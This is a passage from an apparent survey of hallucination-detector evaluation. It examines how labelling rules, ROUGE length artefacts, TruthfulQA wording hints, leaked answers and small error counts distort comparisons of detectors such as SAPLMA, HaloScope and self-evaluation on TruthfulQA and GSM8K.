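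*ContextPRM* (2025) changes what the grader learns instead of widening the range of subjects it is trained on. It trains the grader to judge whether each step coheres with the ones before it, not whether the step is correct, and reports larger gains outside mathematics than earlier graders achieved. If this result holds, checking coherence is useful even in subjects that rely heavily on facts, where a coherence checker should do badly according to the Detection Dilemma.

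The type of grader that does best in mathematics may not do best in other subjects, even when it is trained on them. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compares four graders. Two judge each step of a solution and two judge the whole solution. In each pair, one gives a score directly and the other writes a critique first. In mathematics, among the graders that score directly, the one that judges each step did better, and writing a critique helped. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested all four on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the advantage of judging each step disappeared. The step grader that writes critiques fell behind, while the whole-solution grader that writes critiques improved results in every subject.

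Lee and colleagues trace part of this to the labels. People labelled the steps in the mathematical training data, but a language model labelled those in the other subjects. Zeng and colleagues, who used the same labelling model, checked a sample of 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. When Lee and colleagues added errors to the step labels in mathematics, the step grader that scores directly performed much worse. The step grader that writes critiques did not, so its decline must have another cause.

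They point to long solutions, which give a step grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejected 2% of good steps, it would pass a flawless 10-step solution 82% of the time, but a flawless 50-step solution only 36% of the time. It also tends to reject solutions that contain a mistake but later correct it. The training procedure made this worse by discarding any critique that disagreed with the step labels, which changed the mix of long and short solutions the grader learned from. A step grader can therefore lose its lead outside mathematics, where the solutions are longer and the labels are worse, even after training on the relevant subjects.

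## The view that labels, questions and error rates create much of the gap

Faulty labels can distort a detector's test scores as well as its training. Researchers label GSM8K answers by comparing two numbers, whereas a TruthfulQA label depends on someone's reading of a sentence. The benchmarks also differ in the hints their wording gives and in how many errors a model makes on them. A detector that was equally good at catching factual and logical errors could therefore score differently on the two benchmarks.

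However, a fault in measurement can explain a trade-off only if it favours one detector over another, and does so more on one benchmark than on the other.

### Which labelling mistakes can reverse a ranking

Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a fraction $\beta$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector whose true AUROC is $A$ will appear to have

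$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This follows from the pairs that make up AUROC. If both labels in a pair are correct, the detector ranks the pair in the order the labels imply with probability $A$. If both are incorrect, the probability is $1 - A$. If only one is incorrect, the pair actually contains two right answers or two wrong ones, so the probability is $1/2$.

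With $\alpha$ at 0.25 and $\beta$ at 0, a true AUROC of 80% becomes 72.5% and one of 70% becomes 65%, so the better detector's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Random labelling mistakes reduce every detector's distance from 50% by the same factor, so they can make one benchmark look harder than another without changing how the detectors rank.

Labelling mistakes can reverse a ranking of detectors if they depend on something that one of the detectors responds to. For example, if a labelling rule wrongly marks long answers as errors, a detector that gives long answers high risk scores will gain an undeserved advantage. GSM8K's final-number rule could put reasoning checkers at a disadvantage, because a checker that correctly flags a bad step loses AUROC if the final number is right.

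### Questions and reference answers in TruthfulQA

Bang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data or its input. They argue that many TruthfulQA errors don't qualify, because the model learned the falsehood from its training data. A detector that gave such an answer a low risk score would be right by their definition, but on TruthfulQA it would count as a miss. The GSM8K solution that left out the number of dogs conflicts with the prompt, so it would count as a hallucination. Under this definition, the two benchmarks measure different things, and a detector's scores on them need not agree.

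They also found faults in the reference answers. One states that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalized it for a time after the benchmark came out. Another says there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but some studies dispute this. A third says that "WIKI" doesn't stand for anything. Llama 3.1 models explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", and the scoring counted this as an error.

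Bang and colleagues examined the answers of Llama 3.1 405B under TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scoring, which takes the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. They estimate that more than 200 of the answers scored as wrong, about a quarter of the test set, could have been factually correct. The scoring method causes part of the problem, since a model may give an option a higher probability because its tone is familiar. Detector tests in which the model writes its own answers avoid this, but faulty reference answers still affect them because the judge compares each answer with the references.

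A classifier can also identify some of TruthfulQA's correct answers from the wording of the options. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One method was to pick the option least like the others, since several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. The benchmark's creators tried to match the two answers in format and length.

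Two later studies found that the new version still contains hints. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reduced each of the new version's 1,580 answers to six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, how long it is, and how long and how varied its words are. A simple classifier using only these numbers separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 71.5%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on the answer pairs from half of the questions, without the questions themselves. On the other half, the model picked the true answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

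Negation is the main hint that an answer is true. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation. A detector that gave those answers a low risk score and all others the same higher score would reach an AUROC of 59.5% without using any knowledge of the subject. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the negation features, their classifier's AUROC fell to 59.2%. They acknowledge that "no" is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception, so the hint is partly a result of what the benchmark tests.

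In the benchmark's own tests, nearly all the language models did better with two options than with the original larger set. The extra options should have helped a model that looked for the odd one out, so this is some evidence that the models were not relying on such tricks. But it only concerns models taking the test, and a probe trained on labelled answers has much more opportunity to learn that "no" tends to be right.

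These audits used the answers supplied with the benchmark, but detectors usually judge answers that a model wrote. The hint probably carries over to some extent, because a model that rejects a misconception may also begin with "no". GSM8K solutions end in a number and rarely open with a denial, so a detector that had learned this hint could rarely use it there. Namjoo and colleagues have released 476 TruthfulQA pairs on which their classifier reaches only 52.8%. Testing detectors on those pairs would show how much the detectors depend on these hints.

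Leakage into training data is a concern for both benchmarks. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and researchers wrote GSM1K partly to test whether models had memorized GSM8K. A model that remembers a problem may produce the right number even if its written steps are flawed. This would make the steps less informative and leave fewer errors on which to test a detector.

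### Labels from numbers, judges and shared words

Matching numerical answers to a reference gives nearly perfect labels for mathematics. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard competition problems, using a rule-based checker as the standard. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times as large, reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it.

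A judge of TruthfulQA answers has references too, but some are faulty and many acceptable replies are worded differently. OpenAI has withdrawn the model behind the judge that Lin and colleagues trained, as Bang and colleagues note, so later studies have had to use other judges. If half the answers were right and a judge mislabelled a random 10% of both the right and the wrong ones, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% would score 74%. On GSM8K, with almost no labelling mistakes, the same detector could score close to 80%, so the judge's errors alone would create a gap of about 6 points.

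Studies also label refusals differently. Refusals count as truthful under TruthfulQA's own rule, but Li and colleagues exclude them and other researchers count them as hallucinations. On GSM8K, a reply without a number is wrong. A detector that gives hesitant replies a high risk score could therefore do better on GSM8K but worse on TruthfulQA under its own rule.

Many studies have instead used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that researchers developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Let that sequence have $\ell$ words, the model's answer $n$ words and the reference $r$ words. Then

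$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n + r}.$$

A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Chicago" and the model answers "The city is Chicago, in Illinois". The texts share one word, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is *The Guns of Navarone* and the model answers *The Guns of August*, a history of the First World War, three of the four words match. The score is 0.75, so the rule does not label the wrong answer as a hallucination.

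*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge with human judgment. Three people checked 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The sample deliberately included cases on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Each method flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's flags, compared with 74% of the judge's. These figures would probably be better on an ordinary sample, but they show that the judge is far from perfect on difficult cases.

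Janiak and colleagues then scored several detectors on the same answers with both kinds of label. The largest fall was in perplexity's score on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 85.2% with ROUGE labels to 58.4% with the judge's labels. They report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score. The drop is 26.8 points, or 31% of the higher score. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, switching to the judge's labels raised the scores, from 73.3% to 78.9% for perplexity and from 76.9% to 83.2% for semantic entropy.

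The labels affected detectors unequally, so they also changed rankings. The table compares the AUROCs, in per cent, of semantic entropy and eRank on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. eRank estimates how many independent directions an answer's activations occupy.

| Labels | Detector | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | eRank | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| ROUGE | Semantic entropy | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Judge | eRank | 63.2 | 66.0 |
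| Judge | Semantic entropy | 74.2 | 83.2 |

With ROUGE labels, eRank leads semantic entropy by 4.7 points on NQ-Open and trails it by 5.2 on TriviaQA. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy wins on both benchmarks by more than 10 points, so the trade-off disappears. The model, its answers and the detectors' scores were the same in both comparisons. This is direct evidence that a labelling rule can create a trade-off, in this case between two factual benchmarks.

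Better labels can also reveal a trade-off. With ROUGE labels on Mistral's answers, perplexity scored well above length-normalized entropy, another measure of the model's uncertainty, on both NQ-Open and TriviaQA. With the judge's labels, perplexity scored 6.1 points lower than length-normalized entropy on NQ-Open and 3.1 points higher on TriviaQA.

Answer length probably explains much of eRank's advantage under ROUGE. In the "Chicago" example, extra words increase $n$ without increasing $\ell$, so a long correct answer gets a low ROUGE score. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether right or wrong. An answer's activations can't span more independent directions than the answer has tokens, so eRank also tends to rise with length. The correlation between eRank and length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. For EigenScore,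 a detector that compares the activations of repeated answers, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. The measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 85.2% to 93.5% after one repetition and to 96.4% after four.

The link between length and error is only partly an artefact of ROUGE. With the judge's labels and five worked examples in each prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 72.1% for Llama and 71.3% for Mistral across three factual benchmarks. Semantic entropy reached 77.3% and 73.2%, and EigenScore 74.7% and 69.4%. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because the models elaborated when they were unsure. A detector that responds to length can therefore be useful on factual questions without detecting falsehood itself. In GSM8K, a correct solution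 may be long because the problem needs more steps. Janiak and colleagues did not test mathematics, so it is unknown whether length would work as well there.

Janiak and colleagues tried four other automatic measures in place of ROUGE, including BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words. By AUROC, all four matched the judge less well than ROUGE did. Showing the model five examples of short answers helped more than changing the measure. For Llama, eRank lost an average of about 13 points without the examples when they switched from ROUGE to the judge, and about 3 with them, probably because the examples brought the model's replies closer in form to the references.

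Word overlap is an especially poor way to label GSM8K answers, since the final number is easy to check against the reference. If a solution differs from the reference only in giving 146 instead of 147, nearly all of its words match and ROUGE counts it as correct. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report HalluGuard's results on GSM8K with ROUGE labels as well as a judge's. For answers from Llama 2 7B, HalluGuard's AUROC was 75.89% with ROUGE and 62.29% with the judge. The closest competitor, EigenScore, fell from 74.61% to 58.57%. HalluGuard scored higher with both sets of labels, but changing the labels affected the scores more than changing the detector did.

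A 13-point gap between two studies could easily look like a difference between facts and mathematics if one labelled answers with ROUGE on a factual benchmark and the other matched numbers on GSM8K. Du and colleagues, for example, labelled HaloScope's test answers by their similarity to a reference, so comparing their TruthfulQA result with another study's GSM8K result would be risky.

### Answers that appear in the prompt

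Some datasets have a more basic fault. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and concluded that four of them gave away the answer. In these four, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The paper calls this format "teacher-forced", as opposed to "live generation", in which the model writes its own reply. A detector that reads the model's activations after such a prompt may pick up differences between the two supplied answers instead of the model's uncertainty.

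To measure the leak, they used a control, TxtEmb, that sees only text. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that are common in that answer but rare in the rest of the collection. It then computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

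The similarity is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the answers share no words. If a detector's AUROC is less than 5 points above the control's, Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat its result as an artefact.

The control's formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't rank the hallucinated answer above the correct one. The reported results must come from some variant of the formula, perhaps one that compares the answer being tested with the reference. Such a control would use information that a detector in real use does not have, so a high score would not prove that the wording alone reveals the error.

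The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent. DRIFT, a probe designed by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, is trained on the changes in activations between four of the model's upper layers.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text only) | 98 | 69 | 77 |
| DRIFT | 96 | 73 | 91 |
| SAPLMA | 54 | 75 | 91 |
| HaloScope | 50 | 51 | 67 |

HaluEval is the clearest case of an artefact. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 96% to 62%. The new answers may also have been harder to classify, so removing the artefact may not explain the whole drop. But Namjoo and colleagues independently found that their six features reached 97.3% on HaluEval's question-answering set, where hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3.

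TruthfulQA is also affected, though less severely. The control reached 69%. DRIFT beat it by about 4 points, too few to pass the 5-point rule, and SAPLMA beat it by about 6. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test GSM8K, so their study provides no evidence of a similar leak there. In a standard GSM8K test, the model writes its own solution and the prompt contains no answer, which would avoid this fault.

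The results on HaluBench look more encouraging, as DRIFT and SAPLMA both score 91%. Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard HaluBench as a live-generation dataset, free of the leak. However, Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come word for word from HaluEval. On those examples, their six features alone reached 97.1%. The control's 77% on HaluBench is also well above chance, although a diagram in *PARALLAX* shows it at about 50%. The two probes may therefore have learned largely from the length and wording of the answers.

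The ranking of two detectors on a single benchmark can reverse when researchers change the answers, the model and the implementation. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, HaloScope scores 51% on TruthfulQA, 24 points below SAPLMA. In Song and colleagues' comparison, its scores were about 79%, around 20 points above SAPLMA's. The two studies used different models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the benchmark's reference answers, while Song and colleagues used answers that the models wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe HaloScope as a score based on how poorly a few main directions reconstruct the activations, and they don't mention the classifier that Du and colleagues trained.

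### Too few errors to compare

The number of errors determines how precisely one can measure a detector. The strongest models now solve nearly all of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. A model that solves 97% of them makes only about 40 errors, so every comparison of detectors depends on how they score those 40 answers.

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC, the typical size of the error due to chance. For $m$ wrong answers, $n$ right ones and an AUROC of $A$,

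$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{m\,n}},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both score higher than one right answer, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ the chance that one wrong answer scores higher than two right ones.

With $A$ at 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643. For 40 wrong answers and 1,279 right ones, the three terms in the numerator are about 0.19, 1.46 and 102.70. Dividing their sum by 51,160 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.045. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 9 points, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 84%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

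| Problems solved | Wrong answers | 95% interval around an AUROC of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 660 | ±3 points |
| 90% | 132 | ±5 points |
| 97% | 40 | ±9 points |
| 99% | 13 | ±15 points |

A comparison of two detectors on the same answers can be more precise than these intervals suggest, because an unusually easy or difficult set of errors affects both scores. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5 and each had a standard error of 4.5 points, the difference would also have a standard error of 4.5 points. A lead would then have to be about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. Reducing that threshold would require more errors, either from more problems or from a weaker model, since running the detectors again on the same 40 errors would not help.

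Mistakes in the reference answers also matter more as models improve. GSM8K contains faulty questions, so researchers produced a revised test set, GSM8K-Platinum. Suppose 1% of the reference answers, or 13, were wrong, and a model solved all 13 of those problems correctly. If 400 of the model's answers were marked wrong, the 13 correct ones among them would lower a detector's AUROC from 80% to 79%. If a better model had 40 answers marked wrong, the same 13 would make up a third of them and lower the AUROC to about 70%, even though the detector had not changed.

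Some studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the error rate even with unlimited data. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the error rate, so it would score about 50% on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong, but only 3% on GSM8K with a model that solves 97% of the problems. Its AUROC would be 50% in both cases, so AUROC is safer for comparing benchmarks.

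### What measurement leaves unexplained

People who think the trade-off is real can accept most of these criticisms. Random labelling mistakes shrink every detector's lead by the same factor, and a shortage of errors makes a ranking uncertain without favouring either detector. Neither fault would repeatedly put one kind of detector ahead on facts and the other ahead on mathematics. Faults that favour a particular detector, such as ROUGE's treatment of long answers, can reverse a ranking, but critics would need to show that the comparison they want to explain had such a fault.

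ROUGE cannot explain the reversal that Song and colleagues report for Qwen, because they used AI judges and human experts to label the answers. HaloScope's 15-point lead on TruthfulQA's 817 questions is also too large to be due to chance, unless Qwen made very few errors. V-STaR's 6-point lead on GSM8K is less certain, because it would be barely distinguishable from chance if Qwen solved 90% of the problems. The 9-point lead on answers from Llama 2, an older and weaker model, is harder to attribute to chance.

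Hints in the text remain a possible cause of the gap. Answers that open with "no" might differ from the rest along one of the directions that HaloScope uses. That would help HaloScope on TruthfulQA but not on GSM8K. To test this, researchers could keep the models' answers and the detectors' scores fixed, remove the TruthfulQA questions whose answers are easiest to guess from their wording, and check whether HaloScope still leads.

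## What happens when the same detectors face both benchmarks under one protocol

Giving every detector the same answers and labels on both benchmarks is a broader test than removing guessable questions. The four views predict different results.

If the reversal occurs because detectors read different signals, it should remain, with detectors that read activations beating those that check the written answer on TruthfulQA but losing to them on GSM8K, even after training on labelled GSM8K solutions. If the benchmarks produce different mixes of errors, the ranking could also reverse, but it should vary with the model that wrote the answers, and two factual benchmarks could rank the detectors differently. If trained detectors specialise in their training task, a probe trained separately on each benchmark should do well on both. If the reversal comes from studies using different answers and labels,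 it should mostly disappear.

### How the test works

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet for this kind of comparison. Their main results cover four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each question, a model writes one main answer and five further samples. The software stores them with their token probabilities and activations, and every detector scores the same main answer. GPT-4o mini supplies the labels. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of wrong answers in each part. Each trained detector learns from the training part of the dataset it is tested on.

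A performance gap between two detectors on one benchmark therefore can't come from different answers or labels. Comparisons across benchmarks are less controlled. The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K but not on TruthfulQA, and *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such prompts may change a model's internal states in ways that weaken detectors. GSM8K's labels are also probably more accurate.

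None of OpenHalDet's 16 detectors is a dedicated reasoning checker such as V-STaR. The closest is self-evaluation, in which the model that wrote the answer also grades it. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict teacher and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the risk score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. In an efficiency test with Llama-3.2-3B, the model wrote an average of 68 tokens per verdict, enough to check the working briefly.

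### The scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K

Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent on TruthfulQA, then GSM8K. MIND and PRISM are probes like SAPLMA. MIND combines the activations at the last token with their average over the answer, and PRISM adds a prompt meant to bring out whether the answer is true.

| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 85.71 / 83.19 | 75.09 / 60.14 | 75.15 / 81.44 | 76.89 / 83.01 |
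| MIND | 80.84 / 76.52 | 75.27 / 70.88 | 75.31 / 78.28 | 77.30 / 78.86 |
| PRISM | 81.07 / 71.25 | 75.87 / 53.82 | 73.95 / 76.61 | 75.88 / 77.24 |
| ICR Probe | 72.45 / 51.35 | 67.41 / 65.19 | 62.59 / 52.42 | 59.88 / 54.11 |
| HaloScope | 60.96 / 56.89 | 56.08 / 55.87 | 59.52 / 60.74 | 59.52 / 60.74 |
| Perplexity | 63.23 / 67.37 | 68.86 / 73.72 | 55.75 / 68.47 | 61.56 / 77.22 |
| Self-evaluation | 60.37 / 81.23 | 59.75 / 63.95 | 59.24 / 71.94 | 55.11 / 77.09 |

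SAPLMA scored between 81 and 83% on GSM8K with three of the four models, and with both Llama models it scored higher on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA. A probe trained on each task can therefore work on both, although SAPLMA scored only 60.14% on GSM8K with Qwen3-14B. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise reports that classifiers trained and tested within the same domain averaged an AUROC of 78.3% across six domains, though only 58.5% on code.

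Perplexity scored higher on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA with every model, by 4 to 16 points. One would expect the opposite if measures of certainty missed mathematical errors.

Self-evaluation varied most between the two benchmarks. It scored at most about 60% on TruthfulQA with any model, but 81.23% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B. With that model, SAPLMA led it by 25.34 points on TruthfulQA (85.71 − 60.37) but by only 1.96 points on GSM8K (83.19 − 81.23). The next table gives the same lead for all four models and adds TriviaQA.

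| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +25.3 | +7.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +15.3 | +0.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +6.5 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +21.8 | +3.9 | +5.9 |
| Average | +19.6 | +4.5 | +3.4 |

With Qwen3-14B, the ranking did reverse, mainly because SAPLMA's own score fell. With the other three models, the lead narrowed mainly because self-evaluation improved.

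Other probes show clearer reversals. With Qwen3-8B, PRISM led self-evaluation by 20.7 points on TruthfulQA but trailed it by 10.0 on GSM8K. With Qwen3-14B, it led by 16.1 and trailed by 10.1. ICR Probe led by 12.1 and trailed by 29.9 with Qwen3-8B, and its ranking against self-evaluation also reversed with both Llama models. Across the four models, there are twelve comparisons of SAPLMA, MIND or PRISM with self-evaluation. The probe's lead was smaller on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA in all twelve, and in four, all with Qwen models, the probe went from leading to trailing. So the pattern Song and colleagues describe does not depend only on V-STaR and HaloScope.

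However, the TriviaQA results do not fit their explanation. SAPLMA's average lead on TriviaQA was close to its lead on GSM8K and far below its lead on TruthfulQA. Self-evaluation scored between 76 and 88% on TriviaQA, so it can detect factual errors. Its weakness is specific to TruthfulQA, probably because a model that repeats a popular misconception will also grade it as correct, whereas it may grade a half-remembered name as doubtful on a second reading.

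SAPLMA also had an advantage on TruthfulQA because it was trained on roughly 460 labelled answers from that benchmark, while self-evaluation had no such training. Part of its 20-point average lead may therefore come from hints in the wording, such as answers that open with "no". OpenHalDet includes no control to measure how much.

### Why HaloScope scored so much lower

In OpenHalDet, HaloScope scored between 55 and 61% on both benchmarks with all four models, far below the scores that Song and colleagues reported. On TruthfulQA it trailed SAPLMA by 16 to 25 points, whereas in their comparison it led by about 20 points.

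The two studies use different versions of the detector as well as different models. Du and colleagues compared layers using Llama 2 on TruthfulQA and found that performance rose up to the middle layers, around the 8th to the 14th, and then declined. Li and colleagues use the last layer by default. They also average the activations over the answer instead of taking those at its last token, and they replace the final neural network with logistic regression. Their version has one advantage over the original, because they use the training labels to choose the number of directions and the threshold.

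The last layer does carry useful information, since SAPLMA also reads it by default and does well. HaloScope assumes that errors stand out along the main directions of variation, which seems to have held in the layers Du and colleagues chose. There, a classifier trained on true labels scored 81.04% on TruthfulQA, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. In the last layer, the largest variation may have little to do with whether an answer is right. Running both versions of HaloScope on the same stored answers would show how much the layer matters.

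HaloScope's scores may also contain a clerical error. The scores for the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, including TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The models wrote different answers, so nine exact matches are very unlikely, and one set of figures was probably copied from the other. HaloScope's results are therefore weak evidence on whether internal states trade off against reasoning checks.

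### How firm the other results are

Li and colleagues ran everything with one random seed. For Llama-3.2-3B, they publish 95% intervals on seven datasets, which show how much a score could vary with a different sample of test answers. On TruthfulQA, with 154 test answers, the interval is 67.60 to 82.01% for SAPLMA and 50.29 to 68.01% for self-evaluation. The intervals overlap slightly, but SAPLMA's 15.9-point lead is too large to attribute to chance, because the margin on the difference would be about 11 points even if the errors in the two scores were independent. The intervals do not cover variation from retraining the probe or generating new answers.

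The paper gives no interval for GSM8K and no counts of right and wrong answers for any dataset. Readers can sometimes narrow down the counts from the scores, because AUROC is the share of wrong-right answer pairs that a detector ranks correctly, with ties counting half. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, every score is a multiple of 1/128 after rounding, which would happen with either 64 or 128 pairs. Sixty-four pairs could mean one wrong answer and 64 right ones, or eight of each. In either case, the smaller group has at most eight answers. The same dataset has 996 test answers with Llama-3.2-3B, so SAPLMA's 95.31% on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B is based on far fewer answers.

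SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic word problems, has a similar weakness. Its test split has 140 answers, and nearly all the scores with Qwen3-14B are multiples of 1/675. Since 140 = 5 + 135 and 5 × 135 = 675, the model probably got five problems wrong or, less plausibly, only five right. Li and colleagues' summary table averages SVAMP with GSM8K as mathematics, which raises SAPLMA's score from 60.14% on GSM8K alone to 77.18%.

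The counts are harder to infer from the GSM8K scores. If Li and colleagues used the standard test set, a fifth of it would be 264 problems, and a model that solved 90% of them would make about 26 errors. An AUROC of 82% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. SAPLMA's 2-point lead with Qwen3-8B and 4-point deficit with Qwen3-14B would both be well within that margin, but ICR Probe's 30-point deficit would not.

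The scoring rule also makes weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues use the test labels to choose whether higher scores indicate right or wrong answers, so an AUROC of 45% becomes 55%, and none of their main results is below 50%. On 154 answers split evenly between right and wrong, random scores would average about 54% under this rule. HaloScope's 56.08% on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-14B is barely above that. The rule could hide a serious failure, since a detector that gave higher scores to wrong answers on one benchmark and to right answers on the other would appear useful on both.

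SAPLMA's results depend heavily on the amount of labelled data. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, including GSM8K, which left about 60 per dataset for training. SAPLMA averaged 58.3%, compared with 72.5% on the same datasets in the main test. Self-evaluation, which needs no training, averaged 74.8%. These figures are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but they suggest that someone without several hundred labelled answers might do better with self-evaluation, even on datasets where SAPLMA leads in the main test.

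The gaps can also differ under another shared protocol. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on OpenHalDet, tested some of the same detectors on the same two Llama models in *CHORD*. The table compares the results for perplexity.

| Model | Protocol | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenHalDet | 55.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | *CHORD* | 63.3 | 65.4 |
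| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHalDet | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *CHORD* | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The gaps between the benchmarks shrink from 13 points to 2 and from 16 points to almost nothing. Semantic entropy changes even more. Neither detector learns from labels, so the change must come from the answers, the labels, the choice of questions or the code. One known difference is that *CHORD* counts an admission of ignorance as truthful, while OpenHalDet excludes it, but it is unclear whether that is enough to explain the change.

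### Which predictions hold up

SAPLMA scored above 80% on GSM8K with three models, and MIND scored above 70% with all four, which contradicts the claim that internal-state detectors are ineffective in mathematics. The strongest probes did consistently perform worse relative to self-evaluation on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA. But a division between facts and logic does not explain this well, because their relative performance dropped nearly as much on TriviaQA, which is also a factual benchmark.

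The training view correctly predicts that a probe can do well on both benchmarks when it has labelled data from each. The exception is Qwen3-14B, where SAPLMA and PRISM scored 60% or less on GSM8K even after training on it, possibly because the model gave too few wrong answers for the probes to learn from. The training view also predicts that a probe trained on one benchmark should fail on the other, but these results don't test that because every probe was trained on the benchmark it was tested on.

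The results also fit the mixture view, since the rankings varied with the model and the two factual benchmarks gave different results. Self-evaluation would produce the scores it did if TruthfulQA mostly contains errors that a model also marks as correct when grading, while TriviaQA and GSM8K contain more errors that it can recognize. This is an explanation after the fact, however, because Li and colleagues did not sort the errors by type.

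Some reversals remained when detectors were tested on the same answers and labels, so differences between studies cannot be the whole cause. Those differences can still change the size of a gap or the order of two detectors, as they did for HaloScope and the perplexity scores. The hints in TruthfulQA's wording and the shortage of errors on mathematical benchmarks also remain under any shared protocol.

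### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train probes and reasoning checkers on one benchmark and test them on both. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, came close for probes. They trained SAPLMA on one of six datasets, including TriviaQA and two mathematical sets, and tested it on a mixture of the other five. They then continued the conversation after each answer for up to 20 turns and scored every turn with the probe. If $S_k$ is the score at turn $k$, their detector, SpikeScore, is the sharpest spike or dip:

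$$\max_k \,\lvert S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \rvert.$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 on three successive turns give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady 0.6 gives 0. The average SpikeScore was more than twice as high for conversations that began with a wrong answer, whichever dataset the probe was trained on. Changes in a probe's scores can therefore help identify wrong answers outside its training domain, even when the overall level of the scores is unreliable. But the study did not include TruthfulQA or GSM8K, and it did not compare probes with reasoning checkers.

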